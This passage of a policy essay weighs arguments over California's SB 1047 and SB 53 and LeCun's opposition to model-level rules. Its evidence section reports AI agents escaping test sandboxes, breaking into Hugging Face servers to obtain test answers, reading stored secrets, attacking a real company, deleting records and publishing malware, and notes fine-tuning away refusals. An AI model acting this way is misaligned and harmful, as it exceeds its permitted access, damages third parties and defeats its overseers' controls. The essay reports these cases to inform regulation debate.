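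Wiener also made the bill sound smaller than it was. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he told Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, two firms that invest in start-ups, that the bill created far narrower liability than existing law. That is true, but developers would have had to meet the bill's duties in addition to those under existing law.

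### Which charges fit the final bill

Many of the most alarming charges were about provisions that Wiener later changed. The August amendments removed the penalty for perjury and a planned state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. An earlier amendment had dealt with the duty to shut models down.

| Charge | Earlier drafts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
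| Developers could go to prison | A perjury penalty for knowingly false statements | No perjury penalty |
| A small unelected body would dictate standards | A five-member Frontier Model Division | A nine-member board that approves state regulations |
| Developers must be able to shut down copies they have released | Unclear until an amendment | Only copies the developer controls |
| Developers must promise that a model is safe | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
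| Small teams that fine-tune a model would face its rules | Ng feared the Division could lower the threshold | Only fine-tuning that costs over $10 million |
| Developers must guard against other people's modifications | Yes | Yes, within limits |

Even the critics' claim about perjury was exaggerated when they made it, because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Ng's fear of regulatory capture was better founded, and the bill's final text only partly addressed it. The new board had a seat for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated.

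LeCun's complaint about research is partly right. Meta would have needed a shutdown mechanism and a full safety protocol before starting a large training run. The EU's AI Act requires much less at that stage, mainly a notification. If developing a frontier model counts as "research and development", SB 1047 would have regulated it more directly than the AI Act does. But the bill put no duties on smaller experiments, and no university was likely to spend $100 million training one model. It also let a company train and study a dangerous model, as long as the company kept it secure and used it for nothing else.

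His warning about academic research was about access to models. Universities and start-ups build on models that Meta gives away, so they would suffer if Meta stopped. Representative Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, gave a reason to take this seriously. In her letter to Wiener, which the House Science Committee Democrats published, she noted that Meta had recently withheld advanced models from Europe because of European rules. Wiener answered that SB 1047 would apply to any developer doing business in California, so developers could not avoid it by moving elsewhere. This is a good answer to the claim that companies would leave the state, but it doesn't address researchers' fear that Meta will keep its next model to itself.

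### Modified open models

The amendments did not satisfy open-source advocates. In September the AI Alliance, an industry and research group that promotes open AI, still objected to "undue burdens" on open-source development.

The strongest remaining reason for that objection is that people can modify an open-weight model after release. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning. Ng wrote that there was no known defence against this. Wiener told Piper that a significantly changed model becomes a new one, for which the original developer is no longer liable. But under the bill's final text, a fine-tuned model counts as new only if the fine-tuning exceeds both the computation and the cost limits, and removing refusals takes far less.

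The bill is oddly drafted on this point. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" of the original only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would leave out almost every modified copy. But other clauses required developers to explain in their safety protocols how their tests dealt with modifications in general, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. So Meta could not have just tested its model with the refusals in place and ignored what would happen once somebody removed them.

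For a model that really could help to cause mass casualties, that seems right, and it would be strange to defend open source by asking for permission to release such a model. The problem is with models that are probably harmless. Ng worried that a developer might take honest precautions and a jury might, years later, find them unreasonable in hindsight. The final text required courts to consider, among other things, how a developer's protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. An open developer might look careless beside a closed one, which can monitor its customers and cut them off. Meta's lawyers could therefore reasonably have advised against releasing a safe model. The bill could have made the most capable open models rarer, but "kill open source AI" is too strong, since the bill would have left every smaller open model alone.

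Anthropic had proposed instead that developers write their own safety plans and share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, with much less enforcement beforehand. Wiener accepted part of this, and Anthropic decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Google and Meta opposed the bill, and OpenAI told Wiener that the federal government should regulate serious AI risks.

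### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Part of Newsom (2024) resembles LeCun's slogan. He objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them, and ignored whether the system was "deployed in high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Jeremy Howard had made a similar proposal in April 2024, which Willison records. Newsom also noted that he had just signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI.

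Under SB 1047, Meta would have tested its model once before release, without a separate review for every email the model drafted, so the complaint about basic functions misunderstands how the bill worked. Wiener wanted to regulate the model because the same model that drafts emails might also write malware.

Newsom's other main objection was that focusing on the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous. That is a fair criticism of a compute threshold. But if small models can be dangerous too, the natural remedy is to test more models, including many that universities and start-ups produce, which LeCun would dislike. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He rejected this bill's way of choosing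 which models to regulate, but did not adopt the principle that governments should not regulate models.

Wiener responded to the veto by saying that companies building extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers" (Fortune, 2024). Over the summer, he had repeatedly told the same companies that negligence law already bound them. The two statements are compatible because negligence law mostly takes effect after someone is harmed. The veto still left California without the advance testing he wanted.

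### From the model to the company

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts on frontier models, and Senator Scott Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, which his office says turned developers' voluntary safety commitments into law. Newsom signed it in 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ZDNET's *Can one state save us from AI disaster?* The law focuses on transparency and whistleblower protection. Zeff (2025) explains in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* that SB 1047 would have made companies liable for harm, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to report on themselves.

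SB 53 is no more tailored to high-risk uses than SB 1047 was, but Newsom signed it. This suggests that SB 1047's severity mattered more to him than the distinction between models and applications. New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which also puts safety duties on large developers of frontier models.

SB 53 keeps a compute threshold but concentrates on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to TechCrunch (2025). The revenue test goes some way toward regulating the developer as an organisation rather than individual models. This suits rules on whistleblower protection, security against theft and internal use, which concern how a company is run, whether or not it has released anything. The test also spares the start-ups and universities that LeCun said he was defending. However, it shares the weakness Newsom saw in SB 1047, and may be worse in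 this respect, because a small company with a dangerous model would escape the heaviest duties.

Organisation-level rules also conflict with LeCun's slogan, because they would cover how a company develops models as well as what it sells. But they would address his complaint that rules on AI protect large firms from small ones, since the large firms would bear the burden.

Many opponents of SB 1047 had said that Congress should act instead of California. Wiener agreed that he would prefer one strong federal law, but he doubted that Congress would pass one. The bill would not have applied wherever federal law overrode it. When SB 53 took effect, there was still no federal law to override it, and *California Builds AI Regulatory Regime* presents California's laws as a response to the lack of one.

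By September 2026 Senator Scott Wiener had joined Alex Bores, a New York assemblymember, and Daniel Didech, an Illinois representative, in calling on the leading developers to negotiate a joint agreement on the pace of AI development, with outside parties to verify it. In a press release from Wiener's office, the lawmakers said they feared that researchers cannot reliably stop their models from "going rogue". They wanted companies to act at once, while governments caught up. The agreement would be voluntary, so it would not be regulation in LeCun's sense, but it would limit development itself, which he has always wanted governments to leave alone.

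## Where the two sides disagree, and what the evidence shows

### Can a model do harm before anyone builds an application?

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) states the premise behind LeCun's slogan more plainly than LeCun has. It argues that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity", because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. Supporters of model-level rules have to believe that serious harm can happen earlier, while a company is still training or testing the model. For years they relied mostly on predictions to support this claim, but in 2026 they could point to actual cases.

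In July, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack computer systems. It ran the models without the filters that block hacking in its released products, and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), the models escaped and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test, apparently without any human telling them to.

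According to OpenAI's later technical report, summarised in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that take actions on their own) ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and read 956 stored secrets. About 700 agents joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In its first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face said it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

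An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release was the main driver of the intrusion (OpenAI, 2026), so waiting for an application to regulate would not have helped.

Anthropic reported four incidents of its own, covering seven test runs and four models. A testing partner had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, mistook a real company for the fictional target of the exercise, copied its user data and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it.

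LeCun told Forlini that the year's incidents were "totally preventable". He said that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He blamed the sandboxes' flaws on AI companies' poor understanding of cybersecurity.

A good deal of evidence supports LeCun. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had really been offline. OpenAI also had warnings. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents reaching the internet without permission.

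But a bad sandbox is only part of the explanation. In July, Anthropic took a view close to LeCun's. It described its incidents as nearer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they saw was simulated. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and attacked it anyway. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported a further incident that a leak cannot explain. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and it took a series of unauthorised actions there.

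Even if LeCun is completely right about the cause, his explanation counts against his slogan. Building a sandbox is part of testing a model, and testing is part of research and development, so a law requiring decent sandboxes would regulate research and development. In June 2023 LeCun dismissed fears of losing control of AI by saying that people "are not stupid enough" to give great power to systems they hadn't thoroughly tested in sandboxes (Fortune, 2023), but three years later it was the sandboxes that failed.

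LeCun could reply that existing law is enough. A company whose software breaks into someone else's servers may already be liable, and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management". But liability depends on someone discovering the incident. Hugging Face noticed the break-in and announced it five days before OpenAI said whose models were responsible. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 test transcripts, missed an incident from January 2026, which the company discovered only in August.

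California's model-level law, SB 53, did no better. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but three of its four categories of incident require actual harm, starting with bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the Hugging Face case qualified, and in August a state official told a legislative hearing that it "did not meet the threshold".

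OpenAI has since asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models during training and testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team before quitting, wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*).

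The cryptography findings announced on 5 December are a different kind of case because nobody was hurt. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, told the US government and are withholding their methods. Still, both held knowledge that could do a lot of damage if misused, and no application was involved.

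The findings also give LeCun's side a good argument, because the weaknesses had always been there and finding them early gives defenders time to replace the cryptography. The statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That is a reason to oppose a ban on such research, but not a duty to report the results and guard the model, which is roughly what the two companies chose to do.

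### Is danger in the model or in its use?

Ng took the principle behind his electric motor example from *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Their main example is phishing, the use of emails that trick people into giving up passwords. A good phishing email looks like an ordinary one, so a model can't distinguish a thief's request for a persuasive email from a marketer's. The harm comes from the web page the email links to and from what the sender does next. Training the model to refuse such requests would either block the marketers or miss the thieves, and Narayanan and Kapoor wanted most defences placed elsewhere, for example in email filters.

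Howard applied the same idea to biology. He argued that if someone could use a desktop DNA printer to make a pathogen, securing every such printer would be a big job, but smaller and less invasive than restricting the world's computers.

To reject this, supporters of model rules need to show that some models are more dangerous than others in the same circumstances, and that the developer can reduce the danger. Showing that a model can do dangerous things isn't enough. Anthropic's follow-up experiments come close to meeting this standard. Its researchers ran different models through a simulated hacking exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Because the exercise was the same, the difference came from the models.

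The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the exercise was simulated, so the 30% figure is not a forecast for the real world. But Anthropic also found that more training on good conduct reduced the biased reasoning that it thinks contributed to the incidents. OpenAI, by contrast, found that its own training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting flaws in their environment. In both cases, the developer was shaping the behaviour well before any customer was involved.

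Other results from the same investigation support Narayanan and Kapoor. When researchers added clues that an attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often, although the model was unchanged. Filters outside the model would have stopped the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely. Anthropic's checks before release, which were like those a testing law would have required, did not reveal that Mythos 5 would behave so badly, because nobody had tried an exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real.

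"Safety" here covers at least what a model can do and whether that leads to harm. A developer can measure whether its model can break into a server, and OpenAI has acted on such a measurement. It rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity before release and initially limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Whether the ability leads to harm depends on who has access and what surrounds the model. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since they saw testing as a useful early warning of what attackers would soon be able to do.

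With open-weight models, however, anybody can remove the safeguards around the model. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that the retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "high" risk level. That result is reassuring about gpt-oss, but the test also shows that OpenAI thought it right to examine the model without its safeguards and with no particular application in mind.

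Developers may be able to build lasting protection into a model. O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models still lacked this knowledge after 10,000 steps of further training on the subject, while ordinary safeguards failed much sooner. But the models could still use the information if someone put it in the prompt, so filtering the training data doesn't make a model safe in every setting.

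These experiments all test what models could do, not how often people misuse open models. The events of 2026 don't show that closed models are safer, either. OpenAI and Anthropic kept the models in the incidents above on their own servers, but the models still got out onto the internet, which counts against the view that open release is the main danger.

### Do model-level rules burden research and small firms?

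LeCun thinks compute thresholds are arbitrary. It helps to see what one catches. A common approximation for the computation needed to train a language model is

6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve it. The largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

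6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and well under half of California's 10²⁶. If Meta had stopped training at 4 trillion tokens, the model would have been just below the EU's threshold. The largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, needed about 8.4 × 10²³ operations, a twelfth of the EU's threshold.

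LeCun is right that the compute thresholds are arbitrary. Nothing special happens to a model at 10²⁵ operations, and Europe and California chose thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. The usual reply is that thresholds are only used to select models for scrutiny, not to label them dangerous, much as a tax office may look more closely at people above a certain income without accusing them of anything.

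The strength of that reply depends on what happens to a developer that crosses the threshold. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that a developer who meets the compute threshold but not the revenue one has to publish a high-level transparency report, for which the bill sets no particular standards. A somewhat arbitrary threshold seems fine for that. SB 1047 would have attached yearly audits and a possible bar on release, so a badly placed threshold would have done much more harm. Compute is also at best a guide to ability, and it would not have shown which of Anthropic's models was the reckless one.

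Howard's more basic objection was that nobody can enforce a limit on computation, because thousands of gamers could link their graphics cards over the internet and train a large model together. He admitted that this would be difficult to organise. His objection matters for a law meant to stop everyone from training such a model, but much less for one that requires OpenAI to write a report.

There are few solid figures for compliance costs, and the best-known official estimate is for rules on applications, the kind LeCun prefers. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance for an average high-risk system, worth about €170,000, would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is between 5% and 9% of the system's value, and many of the firms that would pay it are small.

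Suppose a developer spends $100 million on one training run and employs ten people at $300,000 each to test and document the model. Employing them would cost $3 million, or 3% of the cost of the run. These figures are invented, but they suggest why paperwork alone is unlikely to ruin a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

Monitoring is more burdensome than paperwork. OpenAI said its new security measures took "substantial engineering work", caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and use a meaningful amount of computation. A law that required the same of everyone would slow research, as LeCun says. Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a maker of AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such requirements could give OpenAI a "moat" against newer competitors, but added that the protections might still be necessary.

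OpenAI's record makes the suspicion reasonable. In 2025 it lobbied against SB 53 and warned Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb the costs that large firms can. A year later, having already paid for the safeguards, it wanted the law to require them. But the $500 million revenue test could spare start-ups most of that cost if legislators limit the monitoring duty to companies that meet it.

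Open-weight releases did not stop when the EU's model rules took effect on 2 August 2025. OpenAI released gpt-oss three days later, and Mistral, the company that a former minister had said the Act could kill, released the weights of its flagship Mistral Large 3 that December. These releases disprove the prediction that any rules on models would end open source. They are weaker evidence about the heaviest duties, since gpt-oss probably took less than 10²⁵ operations to train. They also don't show how many models companies withheld, which is what the researchers feared Meta would do.

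### Is it too early?

LeCun's argument about timing depends on how capable AI is, and he has adjusted it. In 2023 he wanted to wait for a design that could learn as well as a cat. At VivaTech in June 2026, according to French Tech Journal, he described language models as a way of spreading knowledge rather than generating it and said there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", mocking a phrase of Amodei's. In Seoul that October he made an exception for mathematics and software development, saying that in other fields current AI only replays what humanity already knows, 박 reported.

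The June version of LeCun's claim, which lacked the exception, is wrong because researchers have used AI to find new knowledge. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks that researchers found with Claude Mythos Preview. One significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme built to withstand quantum computers, and the other works on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affects any system in use. By December, the weaknesses being found were in cryptography that the internet relies on.

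The October version of LeCun's claim still holds, because it makes exceptions for mathematics and software, which cover cryptography and breaking into servers. But a cyberattack relies on those same areas, so the claim doesn't show that rules on models are premature. LeCun also said in Seoul that AI doesn't yet understand the physical world well enough, and that robots will need an entirely new kind of system. He may well be right about robots, but a model can delete a company's records without a body.

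A model that only repeats what humanity already knows could still be dangerous in biology, because it can give an expert's knowledge to somebody who lacks it. LeCun's answer is to tune models to refuse, but users can remove that tuning from the open-weight models he wants everyone to have.

The incidents give LeCun more support on the question of an AI takeover. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that a model had goals beyond its assigned task or tried to evade oversight. OpenAI's agents did work together through an improvised message board, which is worrying, but OpenAI traces their actions to attempts to complete the tests. A person who thinks takeover is the only good reason to regulate models could still agree with LeCun, though someone who worries about break-ins has less reason to wait before regulating them.

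OpenAI's experience also fits LeCun's expectation of gradual progress, since its agents misbehaved in small ways for weeks before they reached Hugging Face. The company later wrote that some early signs "could have triggered an earlier response". Gradual progress gives people time to react, but that time helps only if someone is responsible for acting on the early signs.

A more modest argument about timing holds up better: legislators who write rules early tend to guess wrong about what will happen. For example, California's legislators passed SB 53 in 2025 with mass casualties and billion-dollar losses in mind, but within a year an unreleased model had broken into another company in a way the law's reporting duty didn't cover. Arnold and Llerena propose letting a regulator adjust what companies must report as people learn more, and requiring some reports before any harm occurs.
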